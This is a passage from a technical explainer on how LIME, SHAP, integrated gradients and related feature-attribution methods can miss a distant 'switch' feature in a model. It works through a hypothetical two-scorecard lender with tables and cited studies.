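A LIME coefficient compares samples inside the applicant's bin with those outside it, so a helpful feature gets a negative coefficient when the applicant's value is low. Nearly half the weighted samples lie beyond the switch, but x6 still gets a coefficient near zero. The explanation instead gives positive coefficients to x3 and x4, which the lender ignored.

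The effect of the switch disappears here because the samples describe applicants of every kind, and averaged over all of them the two scorecards give almost the same score, close to 0. The difference of 2.2 exists only for people whose x3 and x4 are high while their x1 and x2 are low. Noise centred on the applicant, as in the first table, preserves that pattern, so x6 could reach 0.67 there. To measure the effect of this switch, a tool has to move x6 a long way while keeping the other features near the applicant's values.

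### Two early experiments on wide and narrow sampling

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested LIME on artificial data with a structure like the lender's. A decision tree used the first three of eight features to divide the inputs into six regions, and in each region a linear rule with three active features assigned the labels. They trained a random forest on the data, took one input from each region, ran LIME 100 times on each, and recorded the top three features each time.

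At the default sampling width, LIME mostly selected the features that split the data. Zhang and colleagues then cut the width to a tenth for one input. LIME now selected the three features of the local rule, and one splitting feature that had ranked highly dropped out. With gradient-boosted trees, a second type of model, the narrow setting also recovered the local features, but some signal from that splitting feature remained.

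Zhang and colleagues regarded the first result as a failure and the second as a success, because they wanted the locally active features. Someone looking for switches would judge the two results the opposite way. Six features were relevant to the input, three that selected the rule and three that the rule used, but the explanations had room for only three, so no width could have produced a complete list. Zhang and colleagues recommend that users choose the width consciously, since it determines which of the two structures they see.

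A year earlier, Laugel and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from the half-moons experiment, in which features that mattered globally hid those that mattered nearby. They measured this by drawing a ball around each explained input and checking how well the surrogate's classifications matched the black box's inside it. LIME's surrogates matched the black box less well in small balls than in large ones.

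They also tried to fix the problem with a narrower bandwidth, tuned for each data set. On records of credit-card customers, this raised the average score in small balls only from 0.67 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On tennis statistics, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.83. These experiments used the versions of LIME available in 2018 and 2019, and mostly tree-based models, so the exact numbers may not carry over to current software.

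### Choosing a width by how well the surrogate fits

LIME has a problem with narrow bandwidths partly because it samples and weights in separate steps. *s-LIME* combines the steps by drawing samples at the scale of the bandwidth and weighting them equally, as in the lender's first table. As the bandwidth shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient instead of falling to zero.

The paper measures fit with R², the share of the variation in the black box's output that the surrogate reproduces. For a logistic regression trained on Compas, a data set of criminal defendants, the best average R² rose from 0.42 with LIME to 1.00 with s-LIME. Decision trees showed no such gain. Their output is flat between jumps, so at a small bandwidth s-LIME correctly returns a gradient of zero for every feature. The paper calls such explanations useless and suggests a wider bandwidth or a rule-based explanation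 instead.

No single bandwidth fits every input. For a deep neural network that classified stars' brightness measurements, the best-fitting bandwidths for three inputs were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range. *s-LIME* proposes choosing the bandwidth with the highest R², because in models whose important features were known, that bandwidth also recovered those features best.

For the lender, this rule selects a neighbourhood that excludes the switch. The surrogates in the first table have an R² of 1.00 at a standard deviation of 0.1, about 0.90 at 0.3 and about 0.63 at 0.8. The fit is best where no sample crosses the switch, and worsens as more samples are scored by the second scorecard. Even so, R² is a sensible guide for an engineer who wants the slopes of the applicant's own scorecard.

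A recent experiment varied locality more systematically. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, first convert every feature into yes/no indicators. To make an altered input, they flip each indicator independently with probability

1 / (1 + e^σ)

Unlike a larger bandwidth, a larger value of their σ makes the explanation more local. On average, half the indicators flip at σ = 0 and about 15 per cent flip at σ = 1.75.

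They judge an explanation by its relevance error. This error measures how far the black box's outputs differ from its output for the original input, across all altered inputs to which the explanation assigns the same value as it does to the original. For a classifier, the error is the share of these altered inputs that get a different label from the original. If an explanation mentions only income and debt, for instance, the error is high when many people with the same income and debt get a different decision.

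Koriche and colleagues ran the sweep on four data sets, with explanations of five features, 5,000 samples and ten inputs per data set. As σ rose from 0 to 1.75, the error fell by a factor of about three on Adult, a set of census records, and by a factor of about 1.7 on sets of house prices and student grades, but it didn't fall on COMPAS. They suggest that the black box for COMPAS, which misclassified about 40 per cent of cases, had little local structure to find. LIME's error was about 1.2 to 1.6 times that of their own methods at every σ.

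The results confirm that a short linear explanation usually describes a small region better than a large one. But Koriche and colleagues measure the error on the same distribution of altered inputs that they use to build the explanation. Narrowing the neighbourhood therefore also makes the test easier, because inputs with a different outcome become rarer. The error can fall even if the explanation leaves out a factor that switches the outcome.

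One advantage of their yes/no indicators is that a sample can cross without first moving through a range of values, as it must with x6. If a single indicator selected the scorecard, about 740 of 5,000 samples would cross even at σ = 1.75.

### Sampling at the decision boundary

Instead of changing the size of the neighbourhood, a tool can move it. Around an applicant whom the lender would refuse by a wide margin, small changes produce nothing but more refusals. Laugel and colleagues therefore centre the samples on the decision boundary, where the outcome changes:

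1. Generate inputs in a ball around the explained input, and enlarge the ball until one of them gets a different decision.
2. Draw new samples evenly from a second ball, centred on that input.
3. Run them through the black box and fit the surrogate to its decisions.

On the credit-card data, this raised the average score in small balls to 0.85, compared with 0.70 for LIME with a tuned bandwidth. The samples in the second ball include both outcomes, so the surrogate can learn which features separate them. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that users may need help setting the radii and that one of the radii in their evaluation could be too small to reach the boundary.

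*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) places its samples even closer to the boundary. It starts with 150 slightly altered copies of the input. For each copy, it runs an adversarial attack (a search for a very small change that flips the model's decision), then a second attack that flips the decision back. The two resulting points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. A logistic regression trained on all 300 points becomes the explanation.

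Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on three neural networks for each of six data sets. Its best version had an average R² of 0.91, compared with 0.50 for LIME. The comparison favours ABLE somewhat, because they scored each method on inputs from its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's is small. The radius of the initial neighbourhood made little difference. With 150 copies, increasing it from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the average R² only from 0.908 to 0.890, perhaps because the attacks reached much the same part of the boundary either way.

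Both methods describe only the nearest part of the boundary. Khadka and colleagues reason that this part has the most influence on the decision, but the lender is a counterexample. The refused applicant has x1 + x2 = −0.9 and needs a total above 0. The shortest route raises x1 and x2 by just over 0.45 each, a distance of √(0.45² + 0.45²) = 0.64. The switch in x6 is 0.8 away, so a search that expands outwards from the applicant stops first at x1 = −0.05 and x2 = 0.05, with x6 still at −0.8. If the second ball has a radius of 0.3, every sample in it has an x6 of −0.5 or less, so the surrogate gives equal weight to x1 and x2 and none to x6. It describes one route to approval accurately but omits the other, which leads to a score of 1.3 instead of one barely above 0.

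The result also depends on small differences between applicants. For someone with the same values except x6 = −0.6, the nearest boundary would be the switch, at a distance of 0.6. Samples around the nearest point on that boundary would be approved or refused depending on x6 alone, so the surrogate would drop x1 and x2 and list only the switch. Rescaling x6 could have the same effect by changing which boundary is nearest. If the tool measured x6 in units twice as large, the original applicant would be 0.4 from the switch.

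Three of the four attacks that Khadka and colleagues tried rely on gradients. Because the score has no slope in x6, such an attack would change x1 and x2 even for the applicant with x6 = −0.6. The fourth attack uses only the model's decisions and could find the switch, but its average R² was lower, at 0.83.

### Many features

A region that looks generous with two features covers very little when there are many. The comparison between a cube and the largest ball inside it, which Saltelli and Annoni (2010) make in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, applies to ball-shaped neighbourhoods as well as to one-at-a-time changes. For d features, the ball's share of the cube is

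π^(d/2) / (2^d · Γ(d/2 + 1))

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The share falls from 79 per cent in two dimensions to the 0.25 per cent already mentioned for ten.

The lender's six features form a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 2, and the largest ball inside it fills 8 per cent of it. A ball around the refused applicant that just reaches the nearest approval contains at most 0.5 per cent of the cube. A ball that just reaches the switch contains at most 2.1 per cent, although half the cube lies on the other side of the switch. These are shares of possible inputs, and the shares of real applicants could differ because applicants may cluster in a small part of the cube.

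Enlarging the ball helps less than its radius suggests, because in many dimensions a random point in the ball tends to differ from the centre slightly in many features and rarely by much in any one. If a tool draws 5,000 samples evenly from a ball of radius 1 around the applicant, about 24 cross the switch at 0.8. If the lender used twenty features instead of six, the expected number would be about 0.01.

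Adding separate noise to each feature avoids this loss. With a standard deviation of 0.3, about 19 samples cross, regardless of the number of features. LIME instead draws samples widely and then weights them by distance, which can leave them with very little total weight. In the simplified setting of Garreau and von Luxburg's first analysis, if an input's ten features are all at their averages and the bandwidth is half the data's standard deviation, the average weight of a sample is (1/5)⁵, or 0.00032. The total weight of all 5,000 samples is then 1.6, less than that of two samples at the input itself.

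## Do methods that use distant data solve the problem?

Methods that use distant data solve part of the problem. SHAP and integrated gradients compare a decision with a baseline that may lie far from the explained input, so they can give weight to a feature whose effect begins outside any small neighbourhood of that input. For the applicant whom the two-scorecard lender refused, SHAP ranks the switch feature first. But it also assigns importance to features that the lender ignored, and a modest change to the lender's second scorecard reduces the switch's SHAP value to exactly zero.

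### Comparing a decision with a baseline

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) say in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that baseline methods were developed because of the well-known failures of purely local methods. One such failure occurs on a plateau, as in the model 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. When a model has only one feature, the SHAP value is the output minus the average output over the baseline. If every baseline value of x is 0, SHAP and integrated gradients both give x an attribution of 1.

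However, x gets credit only if the baseline includes values outside the plateau. If the baseline values are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the average output is 0.75 and x gets only 0.25. If they all lie between 1 and 3, x gets no credit, just as with a local sample from that range.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the comparison by arguing that people who blame a cause for an outcome implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For an image classifier, they suggest a black image as the baseline, to represent the absence of everything, and they advise developers to check that the model's output for it is close to zero. Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average input, a sample of the training data and a blurred copy of the image.

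*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. An applicant can't have an "absent" income, for example, and an income of £0 is itself informative.

### SHAP values for the refused applicant

The refused applicant has x1 = −0.5, x2 = −0.4, x3 = 0.6, x4 = 0.7 and x6 = −0.8, and a score of −0.9. If the baseline is a population in which the features are independent and each is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average score is 0, so the SHAP values must add up to −0.9.

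SHAP fixes the features one at a time at the applicant's values and averages the score over the remaining features. The table shows one possible order.

| Feature fixed | Average score afterwards | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.00 | |
| x3 = 0.6 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| x4 = 0.7 | 0.65 | +0.35 |
| x1 = −0.5 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| x6 = −0.8 | −0.50 | −0.90 |
| x2 = −0.4 | −0.90 | −0.40 |

While x6 is unknown, half the hybrid applicants go to each scorecard, so x1, x3 and x4 each move the average by only half their value. Fixing x6 sends every hybrid applicant to the first scorecard, so x3 and x4 no longer contribute, x1 counts in full, and x2 counts in full when it is fixed later.

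In another order, with x6 first, fixing x6 moves the average by nothing, because both scorecards average 0 over the whole population. The SHAP value is the mean over all orders:

- x1 and x2 count in full if x6 comes before them and by half if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so they keep three quarters of their value.
- x3 and x4 count by half if x6 comes after them and not at all if it comes before, so they keep one quarter.
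- x6 moves the average by half the gap between the two scorecards, as far as the features fixed so far reveal it. On average they reveal half the full gap of −2.2, so x6 gets one quarter of −2.2.
- x5 never moves the average.

| Feature | Calculation | SHAP value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | ¾ × (−0.5) | −0.375 |
| x2 | ¾ × (−0.4) | −0.30 |
| x3 | ¼ × 0.6 | +0.15 |
| x4 | ¼ × 0.7 | +0.175 |
| x5 | 0 | 0 |
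| x6 | ¼ × (−2.2) | −0.55 |

The switch has the largest value, whereas the gradient gave it zero and default LIME gave it almost nothing. But the size of that value could still mislead the applicant. If they read −0.55 as the amount a negative x6 takes off their score, they would expect a score of −0.35 after crossing to the other scorecard, which is still a refusal, but the actual score would be 1.3.

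The positive values for x3 and x4 also need careful reading. SHAP measures how a high x3 changes the expected score before anyone knows which scorecard applies, and that change is positive. But the lender's calculation for this applicant doesn't use x3 or x4, so raising either would leave the score at −0.9. They would matter if the applicant crossed the switch, but a list of SHAP values can't show that condition.

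### How the baseline changes the answer

The result depends on how many people in the baseline are on the other scorecard. Suppose a share p of the people in the baseline have x6 at 0 or above, and the other features stay as before. Then the attribution is −1.1p for x6, 0.3p for x3 and 0.35p for x4.

| Share with x6 at 0 or above | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −0.50 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
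| 5% | −0.49 | −0.39 | +0.015 | +0.018 | −0.055 |
| 50% | −0.375 | −0.30 | +0.15 | +0.175 | −0.55 |
| 100% | −0.25 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.35 | −1.10 |

Every row gives correct SHAP values for the same applicant and lender. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes the general point that each background data set defines a different target for the calculation.

If only 5 per cent of the baseline lies beyond the switch, x6 gets about a ninth as much credit as x1, although crossing the switch would still add 2.2 to the score. If an analyst restricts the baseline to people on the applicant's own scorecard, perhaps to make the comparison fairer, x6 gets no credit. The values of x3, x4 and x6 are all proportional to p, the share of the baseline beyond the switch, so raising p to give x6 more credit also gives more to the two unused features, x3 and x4.

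### Integrated gradients and jumps

Integrated gradients can miss the switch even when the baseline lies on the other side of it. If the baseline is a person identical to the refused applicant except that x6 = 0.8, that person scores 1.3, so x6 alone accounts for the difference of −2.2. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the line between the two people, and the slope in x6 is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. So x6 gets an attribution of zero. The other features also get zero, because their values don't change.

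Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method to satisfy a sensitivity requirement, which this result appears to violate. Their proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the model's output is continuous. That is true of networks built from ReLUs but not of decision trees or the lender's model.

In a continuous network, a switch would have to be a steep ramp instead of a jump. Integrated gradients would attribute the full −2.2 to x6 if the average slope were computed exactly, but software estimates it from a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues report using between 20 and 300. If the ramp is 0.01 wide, 20 evenly spaced points between x6 = 0.8 and x6 = −0.8 land on it only about one time in eight. The estimate for x6 is −17.6 if a point lands on the ramp and 0 if none does. With 300 points, one or two land on it, and the estimate is about −1.2 or −2.3. A user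 can catch such errors by checking whether the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs.

### A theorem about SHAP and switches

Amoukou and Brunel derived a formula for SHAP values that covers every model of this type. The model may divide the inputs into any number of box-shaped regions, with a linear formula in each, and the features must be independent. The SHAP value of feature l is then

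φₗ = Σₖ [ (Iₗₖ / Pₗₖ − 1) · Vₗₖ + aₗₖ · (xₗ − mₗₖ) · Wₗₖ ]

The sum runs over the regions k. Each region allows a range of values for each feature. Iₗₖ is 1 if the applicant's value of feature l falls in region k's range and 0 otherwise, Pₗₖ is the share of the population in that range, and mₗₖ is the average value of feature l among them. The feature's coefficient in region k is aₗₖ. Vₗₖ is the region's contribution to the average output just before SHAP fixes feature l, and Wₗₖ is the probability of being in the region just afterwards, both averaged over all orders in which SHAP can fix the features.

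The first term measures a feature's role as a switch. It is zero for any feature that sets no boundary, because I and P are then both 1. For x6, it is −0.225 for the first scorecard and −0.325 for the second, or −0.55 in total. The second term measures a feature's role inside a formula. For x3 in the distant region, W is ¼, so the term is 0.6 × ¼ = 0.15. The sum includes regions that the applicant isn't in, so coefficients that played no part in the decision affect the explanation.

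Amoukou and Brunel conclude that SHAP can credit a feature that is both locally and "globally irrelevant". Their theorem uses an unusual definition of the second term, in which a feature is globally relevant only if it sets a boundary between regions. By this definition, x3 and x4 are globally irrelevant, although they determine the score of half the population. A feature that the model never uses, like x5, gets exactly zero credit when the features are independent. So the theorem shows that SHAP can credit features that affect the score only in other regions, but not that it credits features with no effect anywhere.

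They also describe a cancelling effect. A feature can raise the average output in some orders and lower it in others, so its SHAP value may be near zero even though it influences the decision.

### Explaining a whole region

Their alternative is R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), which explains groups of similar decisions instead of individual ones:

1. For every person in the data, measure how much worse the prediction gets without each feature. This produces one list of losses per person.
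2. Cluster people whose lists are similar, whether or not their original features are.
3. Average the losses within each cluster.
4. To explain a new case, find the nearest cluster and report its averages.

R-LOCO needs only a fixed set of inputs and outputs, so analysts can use it even if they can't query the model. On the two-scorecard function, ideal clustering separates people by scorecard. The refused applicant's group then gets 1/3 each for x1, x2 and x6, and zero for x3, x4 and x5.

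This explanation includes the switch and leaves out the unused features. Neither SHAP nor a narrow neighbourhood did both. However, it gives everyone in the cluster the same numbers, although x6 matters far more for the refused applicant than for the average member, and not at all for someone whose x1 + x2 equals x3 + x4. The averages also have no sign, so they don't show whether crossing the switch would help or hurt.

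Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely inside one region, the attributions of features that set no boundaries depend only on that region's formula. The value for x6, which sets a boundary, also depends on the other scorecard because it reflects the difference between the two. R-LOCO can detect the switch only because of this dependence.

The methods were tested on three artificial functions, with 50 runs. The simplest is the two-scorecard function. The second has ten features and adds squares and square roots, and the third combines products of features with two switches. A method's score is the share of locally active features that it ranks at the top, where a feature is locally active if it appears in the formula that applies to the case being explained. LOCO, the global version of R-LOCO, gives the same explanation for every case.

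| Method | Two scorecards | Squares and roots | Products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LOCO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The scoring leaves out switches such as x6, so a method that never detected a switch could get a perfect score. The experiment measures the opposite error, crediting features from rules that didn't apply.

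The published score for SHAP on the two-scorecard function is also surprisingly low. Choosing two of the five remaining features at random would find 40 per cent of the active features. Exact SHAP values multiply x1 and x2 by three quarters and x3 and x4 by one quarter, so ranking features by these values should find about 80 per cent. SHAP does include irrelevant features, but the formula implies that it does so much less often on this function than the experiment suggests.

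On two real data sets, about diabetes and Californian house prices, Amoukou and Brunel instead set the top-ranked features to zero and measured how much the prediction error grew. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the Californian data, it did best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better after that.

### Why a SHAP value of zero proves little

Bilodeau and colleagues studied how much one can infer about a model's behaviour near an input from attributions alone. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function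 were the whole model.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously around the explained input, and part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. A single training example outside it can be enough.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in a chosen way inside the neighbourhood and follow simple piecewise linear patterns outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks qualify.

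Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the input. The user adopts some rule for deciding from the attribution. The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability with which it recognises a falling model, taken over all the falling models it might face, and its specificity is the same for rising models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

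A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as the output changing and the output staying constant.

For a model with one feature, the attribution is f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Raising or lowering the model's output outside the neighbourhood changes this average, so the attribution can take any value while the model's behaviour near the input stays the same. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have identical attributions.

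The result is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem doesn't cover gradients, because they aren't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect whether a sufficiently small change in a feature affects the output. The theorem also describes a worst case, so SHAP may still be informative about many models, and someone who already knows that a model is linear can recover its behaviour exactly.

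#### A decisive switch with a SHAP value of zero

In the two-scorecard lender example, an applicant with a negative x6 and an x1 of 0, the average, gets a SHAP value of zero for x1, even though each unit increase in x1 raises their score by the same amount.

The switch can vanish too. Deduct 1.1 points from the lender's second scorecard, so that it becomes x3 + x4 − 1.1, and change nothing else. The refused applicant still scores −0.9. Crossing the switch would now give 0.6 + 0.7 − 1.1 = 0.2, which is an approval. With the original baseline, half of it beyond the switch, the SHAP value of x6 is

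½ × (−0.45 − 0.65 + 1.1) = 0

If SHAP fixes x6 first, the average score rises by 0.55, because a typical person does better without the deduction. If it fixes x6 last, the average falls by 0.55, because this applicant would do better on the second scorecard despite the deduction. These changes cancel over all orders, so x6 gets a SHAP value of zero. The other SHAP values are the same as before and add up to −0.35. Added to the new average score of −0.55, they account for the full score of −0.9, with no remainder to indicate that the switch is missing from the explanation.

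This is the cancelling effect that Amoukou and Brunel describe. Half the baseline lies beyond the switch, so a lack of distant data can't be the cause.

Researchers have taken a SHAP value near zero to mean that a factor has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues concluded that rules with SHAP values close to zero had no effect on the trial's estimate of survival. The conclusion may be right, but the SHAP values alone don't establish it.

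#### Average models and real data

To check whether the failures in the worst-case theorem are confined to rare models, Bilodeau and colleagues also considered a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, any complete and linear method gives an attribution at x = 1 with a different sign from the slope in between a quarter and a half of these models.

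They then ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the origins of wines, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and explained 20 examples per network. They tested whether the attributions could be used to judge if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To get the true answers, they changed the feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs.

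SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The results were similar when Bilodeau and colleagues varied the size of the change from 1 to 50 per cent of the range.

The failure on the first question arises partly because Bilodeau and colleagues interpreted a high attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. In the lender example, x1 has a SHAP value of −0.375 because the applicant's x1 is below average, but raising x1 would help. Taking the minus sign as advice to lower x1 would therefore get the direction wrong. They chose this interpretation because published applications use it, so the experiment is good evidence against the practice. The theorem is stronger in this respect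 because it covers every way of interpreting the attribution.

They suggest deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, the user can change it to many random values in that range and check the outputs. If the user knows a limit on how fast the output can change, the chance of missing an effect shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in ten features can move the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 queries detect such an effect over 90 per cent of the time, with no false positives. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that the user varies together.

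The lender's jump violates the assumption about the rate of change, but direct queries can easily find it because it affects half the range of x6. If we try ten random values of x6 and keep the applicant's other features unchanged, the chance that all ten miss the jump is about one in a thousand. The same ten queries also work on the altered lender, where the SHAP value is zero.

### Bringing the baseline closer

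Other researchers see the dependence on distant data as SHAP's main defect. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) simulated three groups of patients whose outcomes all followed one formula, then changed the formula for one group. They explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of a different group, where the model behaved as before. Even so, one feature's SHAP value changed from positive to negative. LIME was more stable, as was their own method, VARSHAP, which adds noise around the explained input and measures how much of the resulting variation each feature accounts for.

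This stability is desirable for a feature inside the active formula but a problem for a switch. The refused applicant's gain from crossing depends on the second scorecard, so a method whose results never respond to changes in that scorecard can't measure the gain. If VARSHAP's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it almost never reaches the lender's switch, and x6 again gets an attribution of zero.

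Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed an adjustable compromise called Neighbourhood SHAP. Ordinary SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from the whole baseline. Neighbourhood SHAP also weights each set of replacement values by exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the applicant's own values and σ is the bandwidth. The attributions then add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and the average output for similar people. With a very large bandwidth, the method becomes ordinary SHAP. As the bandwidth approaches zero, the attributions also approach zero, because the replacement values become identical to the applicant's.

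In one experiment, changing the bandwidth reversed an explanation. A model predicted the number of bicycle rentals on a very warm day. Ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive value, since people generally hire more bicycles in warm weather, but with a small bandwidth the value was negative. The correlations between temperature and rentals had the same signs, though the local one was weak: +0.47 overall and −0.08 among days of similar warmth.

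Ghalebikesabi and colleagues use a motivating example in which x1 acts as a switch. The model's output is 2 × x2² if x1 is above 0 and −x2² otherwise, so at x2 = 2 the output jumps from −4 to 8 when x1 rises above 0. SHAP and LIME give x1 much the same attribution anywhere on one side of the switch. Neighbourhood SHAP gives x1 less attribution the farther it is from the switch, which they consider correct, even though crossing the switch changes the output by 12 however far away x1 starts.

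The same fading happens with the original two-scorecard lender. The table gives the refused applicant's Neighbourhood SHAP values, computed with straight-line distance and the evenly spread population. The last column shows the switch's share of the total credit, ignoring signs.

| Bandwidth σ | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x6 | Switch's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| unlimited (ordinary SHAP) | −0.375 | −0.30 | +0.15 | +0.175 | −0.55 | 35% |
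| 1 | −0.23 | −0.18 | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.33 | 41% |
| 0.5 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | under 1% |

With a bandwidth of 1, the two unused features receive 9 per cent of the total credit, down from 21 per cent with ordinary SHAP, and the switch receives more. At 0.5, the unused features receive almost no credit, but the switch's credit is also falling. At 0.25, the switch receives none. The tradeoff between missing a distant factor and crediting irrelevant ones is therefore weaker than when only the share p changed. But the best bandwidth depends on how far away the switch is, which someone querying a black box doesn't know.

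Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths instead of choosing one. This requires no extra queries, because only the weights change. The plot would also help with the altered lender, where ordinary SHAP gave the switch an attribution of exactly zero. At a bandwidth of 1, the cancellation is no longer exact, and x6 gets −0.11.

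## Why do the usual quality checks miss the omission?

Someone querying a black box doesn't know how far away a switch lies, and the usual quality checks don't warn them when the sampled region is too small to reach it. Khadka and colleagues write that a useful local explanation should be stable, so that slight noise in the input or a new random seed barely changes it, and should have high fidelity very close to the input. Both requirements concern the region the explanation already covers.

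For the applicant whom the two-scorecard lender refused, sampling with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each feature gave the surrogate score = x1 + x2, with coefficients of zero for the other features. This surrogate reproduces every sampled score exactly, and every rerun returns the same coefficients. An analyst would therefore record perfect fidelity and stability for an explanation that omits the switch.

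### Fidelity is an average

Analysts often measure fidelity with R², the same measure of fit as in *s-LIME*. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, averages it over all test cases. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, give a version that weights samples by how near they are:

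R² = 1 − Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − f̄)²

The symbols are the same as in LIME's formula, plus f̄, the black box's weighted average output. Samples with almost no weight barely affect R², and unsampled inputs don't affect it.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes the same point as a formula. Divide the test inputs into regions A₁, A₂ and so on that don't overlap. The overall squared disagreement between surrogate and black box is then

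D = Σₖ μ(Aₖ) · Dₖ

where μ(Aₖ) is the probability that a test sample falls in region k, and Dₖ is the average squared disagreement inside that region. If μ(Aₖ) is zero, region k contributes nothing to the score, however large Dₖ is.

In the lender example, the two regions are the two sides of the switch. The table shows how well the formula score = x1 + x2 fits wider and wider samples when it is not refitted.

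| Noise in the test samples | Share of samples beyond the switch | Mean squared error beyond the switch | Overall mean squared error | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0% | 4.9 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.4% | 5.2 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 7.4 | 1.17 | 0.39 |

The explanation is badly wrong beyond the switch in every row. In the first row, no samples landed there, so the 4.9 is the error a sample would have had. The overall error rises mainly because more samples land beyond the switch.

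Averaging R² over applicants can also hide the switch. With a noise of 0.1, the fit is perfect for most of the lender's applicants but poor for those with x6 close to 0, whose samples fall on both sides of 0. The mean R² would be only slightly below 1, but plotting each applicant's R² against x6 would show that the poor fits cluster around x6 = 0.

### Two meanings of a zero

The refused applicant's explanation gives both x5 and x6 a coefficient of 0.00. The lender never uses x5, so its zero correctly indicates no effect. The zero for x6 means only that x6 had no effect within the range tried, about −1.17 to −0.43. Because the output doesn't distinguish between these cases, a reader could wrongly conclude that x6 never affects the decision.

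A feature can also get a zero coefficient because it never varied in the samples. Suppose a yes/no indicator selected the scorecard and had the same value in every sample. The samples would then contain no information about its effect, and any coefficient would fit them equally well once the intercept had adjusted. LIME's default ridge regression would choose zero only because it penalizes large coefficients.

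None of the checks so far separates these cases. R² doesn't depend on why a coefficient is zero, and more samples from the same narrow distribution would only make the zero look more certain.

### When distant samples hide a nearby error

The regional formula applies to both distant and nearby errors. In the lender example, accurate nearby samples hide a distant error. In Burger's first experiment, samples far from the explained input hide an error close to it.

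Burger trained a small neural network on 2,000 points from the half-moons data and chose 50 places where the network's probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. For each place, Burger added noise with a standard deviation of 1, fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 samples and tested it on 4,500 new ones.

| Distance from the explained input | Share of test samples | Mean squared disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
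| under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| all samples | 100% | 0.0536 |

The surrogate's squared error was about twice as high near the explained input as it was overall. Burger also compared the surrogate with a constant prediction, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the network and 0 means no improvement on the constant. The surrogate scored 0.742 over all samples but only 0.258 in the inner region. Fitting it to the network's probabilities instead of its yes/no decisions made almost no difference. The gap may be smaller for ordinary inputs, because all 50 places lie on the decision boundary, where a nearly straight surrogate fits a curved model worst.

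An even simpler test is whether the surrogate reproduces the output it is supposed to explain. Koriche and colleagues ran LIME on 160 cases from 16 data sets, and in every case the surrogate's output at the explained input differed from the black box's. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap ranged from 0.026 on one data set to 0.783 on another. In 7 of the 80 classification cases the gap exceeded 1, which means the surrogate's output was closer to the opposite class.

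LIME nevertheless had better average fidelity on several data sets than the paper's methods, which force the surrogate to match the black box at that point. On the Adult census data, LIME's fidelity error was 0.144, against 0.152 for the paper's exact method, but its relevance error was higher, at 0.136 against 0.094. Even with 100,000 samples, LIME had a higher relevance error on four data sets than the paper's methods had with 100.

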